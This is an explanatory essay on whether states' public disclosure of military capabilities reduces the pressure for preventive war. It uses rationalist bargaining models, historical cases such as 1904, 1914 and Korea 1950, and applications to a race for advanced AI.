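# Whether Public Disclosure of Capabilities Reduces the Pressure for Preventive War

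## What is preventive war, and how could disclosure affect it?

A preventive war is one that a state starts now because it expects to be in a worse position later. Its leaders see a rival growing stronger, or close to getting a weapon that would upset the balance between them, and would rather fight now than face a harder fight or a string of forced concessions years later. In *Preventive War*, the political scientist Jack Levy sums up this reasoning as "better now than later" and treats the particular quarrel between the two states as secondary. In 1914, German leaders were confident that they could beat Russia alone for years to come, but they feared that by 1917 they could no longer win a two-front war against Russia and its ally France. Japan attacked Russia in 1904, when the trans-Siberian railway was nearing completion and would let Russia bring far more force to bear in East Asia.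 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian facility in 2007 to keep each country from getting nuclear weapons.

A pre-emptive attack can look like a preventive one from outside, but the motive differs. The attacker thinks the other side is about to strike and wants the advantage of striking first. Levy distinguishes a pre-emptor, who does not want a war but believes one is coming anyway, from a preventer, who wants a war soon to avoid a worse one later. In the Carnegie Council interview *The Enduring False Promise of Preventive War, with Scott A. Silverstone*, Silverstone says preventive war is about "fear of the future".

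Governments have a reason to blur the line between preemptive and preventive war, because international law is far more tolerant of a state that forestalls an imminent attack than of one that acts on a distant threat. According to DW's *Israel's Iran attack sparks legal debate* (2025), Israeli politicians called their attack on Iran in June 2025 "preemptive" when US intelligence suggested that Iran was possibly three years from a bomb. The law professor Matthias Goldmann's impression was that most legal analysts saw no imminent Iranian attack. Israel's defence minister used the word again when Israeli and US forces struck Iran in 2026. TRT World's *From Iraq to Iran, why does the US 'preemptive' strike doctrine sound* (2026) traces it back to the Bush administration, which wrote pre-emption into US policy in 2002 and invoked it against Iraq the next year. Investigators later found no active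 Iraqi programme to build weapons of mass destruction. Iraq was therefore a mistaken preventive war, fought against a state that was not building the feared capability, and it is the clearest reason to hope that better information might prevent such wars.

Most declining states do not attack. Britain let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century, and the United States let first the Soviet Union and then China build nuclear weapons. It therefore helps to treat preventive-war pressure as a matter of degree, namely how much better attacking now looks to a state than the best peace it expects. According to Levy, this pressure grows with the size, speed and expected permanence of the rival's gains, and with the belief that the rival will exploit them. It shrinks if the declining state can find allies or rearm, or if the war looks hard to win or likely to cause heavy losses.

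Artificial intelligence has made the subject more urgent. Advanced AI here means AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks that matter to states. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether the prospect of a radical change in the balance of power could tempt states into war, either to secure the advantage or to deny it to a rival. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, points out that great powers with such fears have sometimes launched preventive wars. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, disagree about where the danger lies in a US-Chinese race for advanced AI. Sarah Kreps sees it in a long ambiguous period before advanced AI arrives, when each side can only guess at what the other has, and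 she suggests that a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks the speed is itself the danger. Karl Mueller observes that leaders act on their beliefs, so fear of a disarming strike could move a government to attack even if such a strike were technically impossible.

If states start preventive wars because they fear what a rival has or will soon have, openness about capabilities might help prevent them. Whether it does depends on why states fight when they could have settled.

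### The puzzle of costly war

Wars destroy lives and wealth, and both sides know this beforehand. They could avoid the destruction by agreeing at the start to the same division of the spoils that a war would produce. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) treated their failure to do so as the central question about war. He set aside irrational leaders, and leaders who gain from war while others die in it, and asked how two rational governments, each acting for its state as a whole, could still fail to reach a deal.

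Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a territory worth 1. If they fight, A has a 60% chance of winning all of it and B a 40% chance, and each side loses 0.1 from the fighting, whoever wins. War is therefore worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A on average, and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. A will accept any settlement that gives it more than 0.5. B will accept any settlement that leaves it more than 0.3, so A's share must be less than 0.7. Both states therefore prefer any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 to war.

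That interval is the bargaining range, the set of peaceful settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. If p is A's chance of winning and the two sides' costs are c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub>, the range runs from p − c<sub>A</sub> to p + c<sub>B</sub>. Its width is the sum of the two costs, here 0.2, so the range exists whenever war costs either side anything.

Branislav Slantchev (2014) draws out several consequences in *National Security Strategy*. The present border can lie outside the range. Suppose A now holds 0.8. B, with only 0.2, would rather fight for its expected 0.3, but A would much rather hand over a tenth of the territory than fight for an expected 0.5, so the border moves without a war. The two sides cannot both prefer war to the present border, because their expected gains from war add up to only 0.8 of a prize worth 1. Even a state that is certain to lose keeps some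 leverage. If A were sure of victory, war would still be worth only 0.9 to A, so B could hope to keep as much as 0.1 in return for not fighting.

The result rests on three assumptions, which Fearon thinks mild. There must be some true probability of victory, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Leaders must not prefer to gamble. Given a choice between half the prize for certain and a coin toss for all of it, they would take the half or have no preference. Finally, the prize must be divisible. Some prizes, such as a throne or a holy site, are hard to divide, but Fearon expects side payments and linked concessions to solve most such cases. A coin toss might also settle who gets the prize, but Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, relay Robert Powell's objection that the loser may not respect the result.

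The costs of war are measured relative to the stakes. The same casualties are a large cost in a dispute over fishing rights but a small one for a government that believes its independence is at risk. Higher stakes therefore narrow the bargaining range, so it takes less to push two states out of it.

Older accounts usually held that a state starts a preventive war because it fears decline. Fearon objects that this fear cannot be the whole explanation. The rising state does not want a war while it is still weak, so it has good reason to offer concessions, now and later, that would make an attack pointless. If war happens anyway, something must have stopped the rising state from making such an offer or the declining state from accepting it.

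### Why bargaining fails

Fearon found two obstacles that could keep even sensible governments from reaching a peaceful settlement. One is private information, meaning what one side knows about its own strength or resolve and the other does not. A state knows better than its rivals how well its military reforms have worked, how long its people will put up with a war, and which allies will help. A rival that is unsure of these things may risk a demand that the state would rather fight than accept.

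But ignorance alone does not explain war, since both sides would gain by sharing their information. Fearon wrote that the cause must be "whatever it is that prevents its disclosure". His answer is that each side also wants a good deal, so a weak state gains by sounding strong, and a strong one may gain by keeping quiet to preserve surprise. If A asked for less whenever B declared itself ready to fight, B would make that declaration whether or not it was true, and A, knowing this, would learn nothing from it.

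This is roughly what happened in July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier the German secretary of state, Jagow, had told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The Russian warning was sincere, but Russia would have said the same thing if it had been bluffing, and the warning did little to change minds in Berlin.

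The other obstacle is the commitment problem, a state's inability to bind itself to keep a promise once it is stronger. If A's chance of winning against B rises from 60% to 90% over the next few years, the bargaining range moves up to between 0.8 and 1. A can promise today never to ask for more than 0.7, and may mean it, but no court or police force above states can hold it to its word. Once A is stronger, B will have to give way to larger demands, and B can foresee this. In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. It can do so even if it expects no invasion and neither side has any secrets from the other.

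The same arithmetic shows that pre-emptive attack creates a different commitment problem. Suppose A wins 75% of the time if it attacks first and only 45% of the time if B does. To resist attacking, A needs at least 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65 of the prize. B, which wins 55% of the time if it goes first, needs at least 0.45. Together they need 1.1, but there is only 1 to share. Neither state is rising, so the problem comes from the advantage of striking first rather than from a change over time. Fearon doubts that this advantage is often large enough to cause a war by itself, and thinks it more often narrows the bargaining range, leaving less room for other mistakes.

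Fearon thinks preventive motives are the more common of the two, and cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Levy is more cautious and can think of no war for which fear of decline was a sufficient cause. Their positions are closer than they seem, because Fearon also thinks that in 1914 the fear of Russian growth combined with miscalculation. In his view, that fear made German leaders much more willing to risk a war they still hoped Russia would avoid.

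The war of 1904 shows both obstacles. Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. These estimates add up to far more than 100%, and Fearon traces much of the gap to what Japan alone knew about its reformed army and, through better spies, about Russian weaknesses in the region. Russia, sure of its strength, refused to make real concessions. According to Levy, Japanese leaders were also watching the railway, the growing Russian fleet in the Far East and the new fortifications at Port Arthur. Disclosing more about the Japanese army might have changed Russia's estimate of its chances, but it would not have delayed the railway.

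Slantchev adds a third reason bargaining can fail, which is that peace may use up resources too. If A and B must each spend 0.15 on arms every year to deter each other, peace leaves them only 0.7 to share. A war that removed the need for those arms would still leave 0.8, so no peaceful settlement could give both sides as much as they expect from fighting.

### What a state can disclose, and how

Disclosure means making a capability, or the effort to build one, known to a rival. A state might reveal its present strength, meaning the number and training of its troops and the quality of its weapons, which affects how a war would go if it started tomorrow. It might also reveal whether it is trying to build a capability, which was the fact in dispute over Iraq in 2003. The likely pace of growth is a forecast, and governments care about it because a short-lived advantage is easier to tolerate than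 a lasting one. Levy holds that Britain chose to appease Germany in the 1930s chiefly because it expected the German advantage to be temporary. Intentions are harder to show than any of these, because even a government that opens its accounts cannot show what its successors will want when they are stronger.

The effect of disclosure also depends on the channel. A statement is the easiest to make, and Fearon's argument about announcements applies to it in full, unless the leader makes it in public and would be punished at home for bluffing. An announcement or a deed carries weight when it is a costly signal, an action that persuades because a state with other intentions or less strength would not be willing to take it. A demonstration can be a costly signal, as in Slantchev's example of military manoeuvres, where badly trained troops visibly perform badly. Publication can be one too, because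 an open debate over the military budget shows how far preparations have gone and how much support they have. Slantchev also notes a drawback, that an enemy can use what it learns.

Inspection goes further because it lets a rival check a disclosure instead of trusting it. Inspectors may also publicise what a state is holding back. On 12 June 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, stated that Iran was not fully cooperating with it; Israel attacked the next day. AI is harder to inspect. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are so closely integrated, and often so alike, that checking one would mean intruding on a state's military and economic secrets. Leaks are the only channel that the state does not choose. A rival may believe a leaked document because nobody meant it to be seen, or may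 suspect that it was planted.

Mueller's list of ways to avert an attack on an AI programme, in the same volume, includes both concealing the facilities, as protection, and transparency, as reassurance. A state that does both has to decide what to show and what to hide. Whether disclosure lowers the pressure for preventive war depends on what the state reveals, whether the rival has reason to believe it, and whether ignorance about the present or distrust of promises about the future was preventing a settlement.

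## Can disclosure settle a dispute over who is stronger now?

Suppose that the strength of A and B is not changing, but only B knows how strong B is. Disclosure looks most promising in this case, because A lacks only a fact that B could supply.

### A safe demand and a risky one

A and B again dispute a territory worth 1, and war costs each side 0.1. A would win a war 70% of the time if B is weak and 40% of the time if B is strong, and A thinks the two cases are equally likely. A makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand, and B accepts or fights.

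A weak B expects 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 from war, so it accepts any demand up to 0.8. A strong B expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so it accepts no demand above 0.5. If A demands 0.5, B accepts whether it is weak or strong, and A gets 0.5. If A demands 0.8, a weak B accepts, but a strong B fights, which leaves A with 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. If B is equally likely to be weak or strong, demanding 0.8 gives A 0.55 on average. That is more than 0.5, so A demands 0.8, and war follows half the time.

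Neither side has made a mistake. Fearon shows that the same trade-off arises under very broad conditions: a larger demand raises the risk of war but gains more if the other side gives in, and unless war would be very costly to A, its best demand carries some risk. In the example, A gambles whenever it thinks the chance that B is strong is below 60%. If war cost each side 0.2, the safe demand would rise to 0.6 while the gamble would still be worth 0.55, so A would make the safe demand.

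If B can prove its strength, the two sides avoid war. A demands 0.8 from a weak B and 0.5 from a strong one, and both accept. A's average payoff rises from 0.55 to 0.65, but B gains nothing. A strong B gets the same 0.5 it expected from fighting, so A keeps everything saved by avoiding war.

Proof of military strength would not settle every dispute, because A may also be unsure how costly B would find a war. Suppose both sides agree that each has an even chance of winning, but A does not know whether fighting would cost B 0.05 or 0.35. A can safely demand 0.55. A demand of 0.85 is worth 0.625 on average, so A again risks war by demanding more. Fearon uses this possibility to argue against the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who held that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. In this example the two sides agree about their relative strength, and letting A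 inspect all of B's forces would not reveal B's cost of fighting.

### Mutual optimism

Blainey's explanation still covers many cases, since often both sides are guessing. Slantchev works out how far apart their guesses must be to rule out a settlement. Let q<sub>A</sub> be the probability that A gives to B's being weak, and q<sub>B</sub> the probability that B itself gives to this. With the chances of victory used above, no settlement can satisfy both when

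(q<sub>A</sub> − q<sub>B</sub>) × (0.7 − 0.4) > 0.1 + 0.1.

The left side is the disagreement multiplied by how much it matters, and the right side is the total cost of war. If A is 90% sure that B is weak and B thinks this is only 20% likely, the left side is 0.21, and they fight. If A is only 80% sure, it is 0.18, and a small bargaining range remains. An untested weapon makes such disagreements more dangerous. If it might give A either a 90% or a 10% chance of winning, war follows when the two sides' estimates of how likely it is to work differ by just over 25 percentage points.

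Disclosure helps by bringing the two estimates together. Fighting does the same but is far more destructive. In Slantchev's account, most wars end before either side is destroyed because both sides learn from the battles roughly where they stand. States can also learn from other states' battles. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa 2026) summarises Tchaouchev's (2025) study of the spread of gunpowder artillery in the fifteenth century as finding that early uncertainty about what cannons could do fuelled conflict, and that later demonstrations on the battlefield reduced conflict by aligning states' beliefs.

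Disclosure can do more to settle a dispute that comes from private information than one that comes from different readings of the same facts. Fearon argues that fully rational governments with the same information should reach the same estimate, so a lasting disagreement must come from private information. But he grants that war is complex, and that analysts with identical facts may still reach different conclusions. Slantchev gives the example of an army that trusts its doctrine of attack facing one that trusts its tactics of defence. The two governments would still disagree even if both doctrines were public.

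### Why words alone fail

In the worked example, a weak B that could pass for strong would keep 0.5 of the territory instead of 0.2. B will therefore claim to be strong whether or not it is, and A gambles as before. Fearon proves that making announcements without any sacrifice does not change the risk of war.

For a claim of strength to work as a costly signal in the example, making it must reduce B's payoff by more than 0.3, the amount a weak B would gain by a successful bluff. Fearon's examples of such signals include building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances and staking a leader's standing at home. Many of these also make war more likely. Mobilisation is informative because it creates a real danger of war, which a state reluctant to fight would not accept. Costly signals therefore do not generally remove the risk of war by miscalculation, and they may increase it.

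Claims of weakness are no more reliable than claims of strength. A strong state that expects to fight may feign weakness to keep its enemy overconfident and unprepared, giving up the chance of a better settlement for a better chance of victory. Slantchev points out that better means of communication cannot solve this problem, because the state would not use them.

### The unravelling argument

Suppose B cannot lie, but can only prove its strength or stay silent. Economists have studied this problem, mostly for sellers and buyers, since Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published papers on it in 1981. They conclude that B cannot keep silent.

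Suppose B's chance of winning a war is 30%, 40%, 50% or 60%, each equally likely, and B can prove which by admitting inspectors. Suppose also that A and B split equally what they save by avoiding war, so that B's share of the territory equals the chance of winning that A believes B has. If B never admitted inspectors, A would assume the average, 45%, so B would do better to admit them if its chance were 60%. A would then take a refusal to mean an average of 40%, so B would also do better to admit them if its chance were 50%. A refusal would now mean an average of 35%, so B would admit them if its chance were 40% too. B has no reason to admit inspectors only if its chance is 30%, and A can infer this from its refusal. A therefore doesn't have to insist on inspection, as long as it assumes that a state that refuses has the lowest possible chance of winning.

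This argument depends on the strongest B gaining something by disclosing its strength. If the argument held everywhere, governments would need only a trustworthy means of proof to stop wars over hidden strength.

In the original example, where A makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand, a strong B gets 0.5 whether it proves its strength or fights, so it has no reason to disclose. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) studies this situation in general. Its leading case is a buyer who could prove to a monopolist how much she values a good, but would then have to pay exactly that much. The paper shows that such games have many equilibria, ranging from full disclosure to none, so we cannot predict from theory alone whether B will disclose. A could tempt a strong B by promising to demand only 0.45 if B proves its strength. Averaged over both kinds of B, A would get 0.625, which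 is better than gambling. But once A had seen the proof, it would do better to demand 0.5, and B knows this.

The argument also fails if B cannot prove all that matters. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) notes that unravelling can break down when a party can verify only part of its information. A government, for example, can show its tanks more easily than the morale of their crews. A party may also withhold evidence. In an example from *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), a hedge fund hides its bad early returns by presenting a shorter trading record, and investors cannot tell that anything is missing because they do not know when trading began. A state could likewise hide failed missile tests by announcing only the successful ones, since its rivals do not know how many tests there were.

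Proof may also cost more than it is worth. According to *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), a cost stops unravelling only if it is large enough to offset the benefit of disclosure. If A and B share the savings from peace equally, a strong B in the worked example gets 0.6 by proving its strength and 0.5 by fighting. It would therefore accept inspections that cost it 0.05, but not inspections that cost it 0.15.

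*Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) deals with a different obstacle, which arises when the other side has only a few possible responses. If A can only attack B or leave it alone, a B strong enough to deter an attack gains nothing by showing exactly how strong it is, and a somewhat weaker B may be able to deter one too by presenting the same vague evidence.

For military secrets, the most serious obstacle is that proving strength can expose a weakness. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which B has a weak point in one of two places. A would gain from a sneak attack on the right place but lose more by striking the wrong one, so it does not attack while it has to guess. Inspectors sent to assess B's army would also discover where the weak point is. A strong B therefore keeps them out, and if A initially thinks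 B is probably weak, they go to war.

Something similar happened in Korea in 1950. American leaders wanted to know whether China would fight if their troops moved into the North. Aircraft found no Chinese troop movements, intelligence from Beijing showed no preparations for war, and allies with links to China had heard nothing convincing. The Americans took the lack of evidence as a sign of weakness, as the unravelling argument predicts, and went north. China secretly moved more than 300,000 soldiers into Korea, marching only at night, and dealt the unprepared Americans a serious blow. Slantchev thinks it fairly clear that the United States would have stayed out of the North had it seen this army. But China had no air force to protect the troops, and displaying them might have led to bombing instead of a settlement.

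In principle there are ways round this. B might be able to reveal its strength without its weak point, in which case the unravelling argument works again, as Clifton observes in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* Or B might disclose everything on condition that A first binds itself to accept a settlement and make no other use of what it learns. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that parties able to make such conditional promises can always reach an outcome that no alternative would improve for everyone. They have in mind computer programs that can read each other's code. For human governments the nearest equivalent may be the thought experiment in *Conditional Recall* (2025), where generals inspect each other's bases after taking a pill that controls what they will remember. Without the pill, B would have to trust A's promise, and A could break it as soon as the inspectors came home.

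### When more information makes war likelier

Full and certain proof removed the war in the worked example, but partial information may not. Suppose A now thinks there is a 70% chance that B is strong, so it makes the safe demand and there is peace. Then B holds public military exercises, in which a fifth of strong armies perform badly and a fifth of weak ones perform well. If B performs badly, A puts the chance that B is strong at only 37% and demands 0.8. A strong B refuses this demand, and war follows. The exercises have raised the chance of war from zero to 14%.

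The kind of error matters. Suppose the odds are again even, which led A to gamble, but B now holds exercises that a strong army always passes and a weak one passes 60% of the time. A pass raises the chance that B is strong to 62.5%, which is enough for A to make the safe demand. A B that fails must be weak, and gives way. War never happens, although many weak armies still go undetected. A display that weak armies sometimes pass can therefore keep the peace where one that strong armies sometimes fail would lead to war. Clifton makes the wider point that, even if perfect disclosure and commitment would remove such conflicts, small improvements in either could make them worse.

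Information can also reach only one side. States hold secret exercises and fight proxy wars partly to find out how strong they are. Gibilisco and colleagues model a state that does not know its own strength and can spend resources to learn it privately before a rival makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The rival cannot tell whether the state has done so. If the state never learns its strength, the rival offers exactly what fighting would be worth to it on average, the state accepts, and there is no war. But that offer leaves the state indifferent between accepting and fighting, which is when a little more knowledge is most likely to change its decision. The lowest offer the state would accept without learning its strength therefore also gives it the strongest reason to learn.

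In the model, the risk of war is greatest when the cost of learning is moderate. Suppose two states are evenly matched, war costs each about 0.19, and the uninformed state's true chance of winning lies anywhere between 25% and 75%. By the paper's formulas, if learning costs less than about 0.016 of the prize, the state always learns and war breaks out 25% of the time. As the cost rises towards 0.0625, the state learns less often, but the rival offers it less because it is less worried about facing an informed opponent. The lower offers raise the risk of war by more than the reduced learning lowers it, so the risk climbs to 40%. Above that cost, the state stops learning and the risk drops to zero.

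If uncertainty is large compared with the costs of war, the rival may stop trying to satisfy an informed opponent and make a low offer that only a weak one would accept. An uninformed state rejects this offer, but a state that has learned it is weak accepts it, so learning prevents some wars. Greater uncertainty can therefore sometimes make peace more likely, but only when a good part of it concerns the state's own costs of fighting. The paper finds that more uncertainty about relative power, which is what military disclosures mostly reveal, never lowers the risk of war. Gibilisco and colleagues suggest that a state might publicise its exercises but censor the results, so that its rival would at least know it was dealing with an informed opponent.

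Sorokin and Winter (2026), in *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, reach a more hopeful result for a crisis in which neither side makes offers and each decides how long to hold out while the danger of disaster mounts. If both sides come to judge more accurately what winning would be worth to them, without becoming more optimistic on average, disaster becomes less likely. A side that learns it has little at stake gives way sooner, and one that learns it has a lot at stake holds out longer. The first effect is larger because the crisis ends as soon as either side gives way. But when the two sides start out unequal, better information on one side alone can make disaster more likely. The information stays private throughout, so the result is evidence that self-knowledge is valuable in a crisis, and only indirect evidence for disclosure.

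### What carries over to preventive war

A declining state compares attacking today with the best peace it expects, and its estimate of present strength affects the value it places on attacking. If victory is worth 1, the losses from fighting are 0.1, and the state thinks it would win 70% of the time, war is worth 0.6 to it. Proof that its true chance is 40% cuts this to 0.3, which could be enough to deter it. A rising state that is stronger than its rival believes can therefore gain from proving its strength, provided the proof does not help the attacker. If the rising state is weaker than its rival believes, disclosure makes attacking now look better.

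The value of peace depends on what the rising state will be able to demand later, and proof of its present strength does not limit those demands. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two causes of war to a race for superintelligence and finds that both add to the risk, but gives more weight to the commitment problem.

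## Does disclosure help when a rival is growing stronger anyway?

If one state is gaining strength on another quickly enough, the two can end up at war even when neither has anything left to disclose. This is possible even if they agree about everything that bears on the war, including who would win today, who would win in five years, what each would lose in the fighting and what each wants.

### War without secrets

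*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains how a shift in power can lead to war. In its model, two states share a stream of benefits, such as the yearly income from a territory. Either can fight to lock in its expected share, but fighting destroys part of the stream. The temporarily weak state has to buy off the temporarily strong one. It can hand over everything it has today and promise payments later. But once it has grown strong, it will accept no less than it could win by fighting, so nobody will believe a promise that leaves it with less. The other state attacks if today's payment and the believable part of the promise add up to less than it could lock in by attacking. Powell shows that this happens whenever the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the two states save by keeping the peace.

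Slantchev reduces the argument to two periods. A territory is worth 1 in each period, and whoever wins a war holds it from then on. The declining state would win with probability *h* in the first period but only *l* in the second. A war costs the declining state *a* and the rising state *b*.

An attack in the first period is worth 2*h* − *a* to the declining state, because victory brings the territory for both periods. If the declining state holds back, the most it can get in the first period is the whole territory, worth 1. In the second period the rising state could get (1 − *l*) − *b* by fighting and will not settle for less, which leaves at most *l* + *b* for the declining state. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + *l* + *b*, and the declining state attacks when 2*h* − *a* is greater than that. Rearranged, the condition is

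2*h* − *l* − (*a* + *b*) > 1.

Better offers from the rising state cannot change this, because the calculation already assumes that it gives away everything in the first period and all that is saved by avoiding war in the second. If *h* is 0.8 and each side loses 0.1 by fighting, an attack is worth 1.5 to the declining state. The dividing line between settlement and war is then a fall in the declining state's chance of winning to 0.4. If it falls only to 0.5, peace is worth up to 1.6 and a settlement exists, but if it falls to 0.3, peace is worth at most 1.4 and war follows.

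Peace is easier to sustain in a model with only two periods. In Powell's version the stream of benefits never ends, and if both states care about the distant future almost as much as the present, one period's territory is worth almost nothing as a bribe. War then follows when Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*, where Δ is the fall in the declining state's chance of winning and *d* is the fraction of the stream that war destroys. If war destroys a tenth, a fall of just over 11 percentage points is enough to cause war, compared with more than 40 in the two-period example, where war also destroys a tenth of the total.

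The declining state in the example fears a poor peace rather than an invasion, and Fearon sees the 1991 Gulf War the same way. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough oil to drive a hard bargain. Similarly, Russian leaders before 1914 might have liked to promise not to press Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans, if this would have removed Austria's temptation to attack. Fearon thinks the promise was so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Austria would have had to give way to a stronger Russia, and Russia would have taken advantage, whatever its leaders had earlier intended.

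Proof of modest intentions would therefore not remove the problem. In Fearon's model, each side already fully understands the other's motives, and they fight partly because they agree about how power is shifting. (*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds doubt about motives by modeling a state with a decisive lead in AI that may or may not want to exploit it.) The declining state also has a commitment problem. If it could commit to fighting in the second period rather than accepting harsher terms, its rival could not impose them, and the declining state would have no reason to attack in the first.

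Powell thinks accounts of war based on private information misread some cases. He cites Fearon's observation that after a few years of civil war both sides usually know each other's strength and resolve quite well, yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. He also points to 1939, when learning more about Germany made Britain readier to fight. Britain and France made larger and larger concessions to Hitler while they were unsure what he wanted. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, British leaders became increasingly sure they were unwilling to give him what he wanted. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote of Hitler's ambitions in the East, "I don't see any way of accommodating him."

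Germany was also uncertain about Britain, and Powell asks whether this caused the war. He doubts that Hitler would have pressed Poland in the spring of 1939 had he known that Britain would stand firm. But Hitler attacked Britain in the summer of 1940, when its resolve was no longer in doubt, and Powell concludes that Hitler would have fought Britain at some point anyway. Powell admits that this is a judgment about a counterfactual, but if he is right, better information would have changed when the war began but not prevented it.

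Some evidence also comes from a laboratory experiment, *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022), in which pairs of people bargained over two prizes in succession. The player whose chance of winning a fight rose between the two stages made the offers, and the other could accept or fight. Only the declining player could start a war, so fear of attack could not explain one, and both players knew each other's strength and costs. Wars were rarer when the shift in power was smaller, and when the rising player could make a binding offer for the second stage. But the differences were much less sharp than in the theory, where war happens either always or never.

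Abbink and colleagues also found fewer wars when players could exchange messages before each round or played the same partner repeatedly. Both players already knew the balance of power, so the messages cannot have worked by revealing it. People seem to trust promises more than the theory predicts, though governments whose survival is at stake may be less trusting.

### Disclosing how fast the rise will be

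In practice, a declining state rarely knows how fast its rival will grow. In this example, *h* is still 0.8 and the costs are still 0.1 each, but the rival may grow slowly, leaving the declining state with a 50% chance of winning in the second period, or quickly, leaving it with a 30% chance. Only the rival knows which.

Let *q* be the probability that the declining state assigns to a fast rise. Peace is worth up to 1.6 if the rise is slow and up to 1.4 if it is fast, so on average it is worth at most 1.6 − 0.2*q*. An attack is worth 1.5 either way because it comes before the shift. The declining state therefore attacks if *q* is greater than one half.

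If the declining state puts the chance of a fast rise at 40%, it does not attack, and even a fast riser gets through the dangerous period unharmed. If the true pace were disclosed, it would attack only fast risers, so the risk of war would go from zero to 40%. If the declining state instead puts the chance at 60%, it attacks without waiting to find out the pace. Disclosure then spares slow risers, and the risk of war falls from 100% to 60%.

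The pattern does not depend on these illustrative numbers. Disclosure lets the declining state distinguish rivals it would rather attack from those it would accept. This lowers the risk of war if fear would otherwise lead the state to attack all of them, and raises it if the state would otherwise leave them all alone.

The declining state gains from disclosure in both cases. When it puts the chance of a fast rise at 40%, knowing the pace of the rise increases its highest expected payoff from 1.52 to 1.56, even though that knowledge sometimes leads it to fight. A government can therefore have good reason to demand information that makes war more likely.

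In the crisis Sorokin and Winter study, better information helped because either side could end the crisis by giving way. In the example here, a fast-rising state cannot end the danger by giving way, because even handing over the whole territory is not enough. They also distinguish better information from higher stakes, which make both sides hold out longer and peace less likely. News of a rival's fast rise combines the two, because the declining state learns that more depends on acting now than it had thought.

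Imprecise disclosure can be safer than full disclosure. Suppose the declining state puts the chance of a fast rise at 60%, and inspectors never mistake a slow riser for a fast one but detect a fast one only 40% of the time. When they find nothing, the declining state's estimate drops to 47%, low enough that it does not attack. War then happens 24% of the time, compared with 60% if the inspectors were perfect. The declining state would still prefer perfect inspectors, so it would have a reason to keep pressing for better ones.

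### How frightened are declining states to begin with?

In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, Levy traces the preventive motive to leaders' perceptions of decline, which makes it hard to test. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* points out that a researcher needs to measure what leaders expected, which data on states' actual power do not show.

Two other studies account for uncertainty in such forecasts. In the model of *Peaceful Uncertainty*, states have to estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars, but fewer than in models where states foresee the shift exactly, and the paper finds support for this in data on interstate wars. *Essays on Power Shifts, Information Uncertainty and International Conflict* measures how uncertain states were about future military power, and finds that a large expected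 shift does less to provoke war when states are more uncertain about it. Perhaps a government that can still attack next year sees little harm in waiting to learn more.

If so, a disclosure that turns a vague worry about a large shift in power into a firm forecast could be dangerous. Neither result is direct evidence of this, because the uncertainty in these studies did not come from governments choosing to hide or reveal their capabilities. States may also be uncertain about a rival for reasons that make war less likely, such as distance or a lack of quarrels.

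Most declining states do not attack, which suggests that they are usually not afraid enough for disclosure to calm them. For many of them, the truth would only confirm that they can tolerate the rival's rise. But if the rival is rising much faster than they think, disclosure can only add to the danger. The case for disclosure is stronger when a government already suspects the worst of a particular rival, as the Bush administration did of Iraq in 2003.

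### Which rising states want to disclose

A slowly rising state gains by proving that it is slow. If the declining state would otherwise attack, the proof prevents a war. If not, the proof reduces the territory the rising state must give up to keep the peace. When the declining state puts the chance of a fast rise at 40%, the rising state must hand over 0.98 of the territory in the first period to prevent an attack. A state that has proved it is slow must hand over only 0.9. A fast riser wants to look slow or at least leave the matter unclear. At the same 40% estimate, it gets 0.62 over the two periods by staying silent and would get 0.3 from a war.

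If slow risers can prove their pace, the unravelling argument from the previous section applies. Every slow riser discloses, and the declining state concludes that a silent rival must be rising fast. It attacks that rival, although without any disclosure it would have attacked nobody. Each slow riser saves a little territory by disclosing, but the result is war with every fast riser, which no individual slow riser has a reason to take into account.

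Fuerst, in a dissertation on relations between rising and declining states, is more optimistic. He argues that rising states have strong incentives to show that fears of a coming shift are unwarranted, so scholars have generally overrated the danger of power shifts. His model suggests that reassurance is common and effective. That fits slow risers well. But a fast riser has even more to gain from being thought slow, so a declining state has to judge how hard a reassuring gesture would have been for a state that was hiding something. A state can show off a new weapon much more easily than it can prove that it has no faster programme elsewhere. If a state cannot prove that its rise is slow, rivals learn nothing from its silence and the unravelling does not start.

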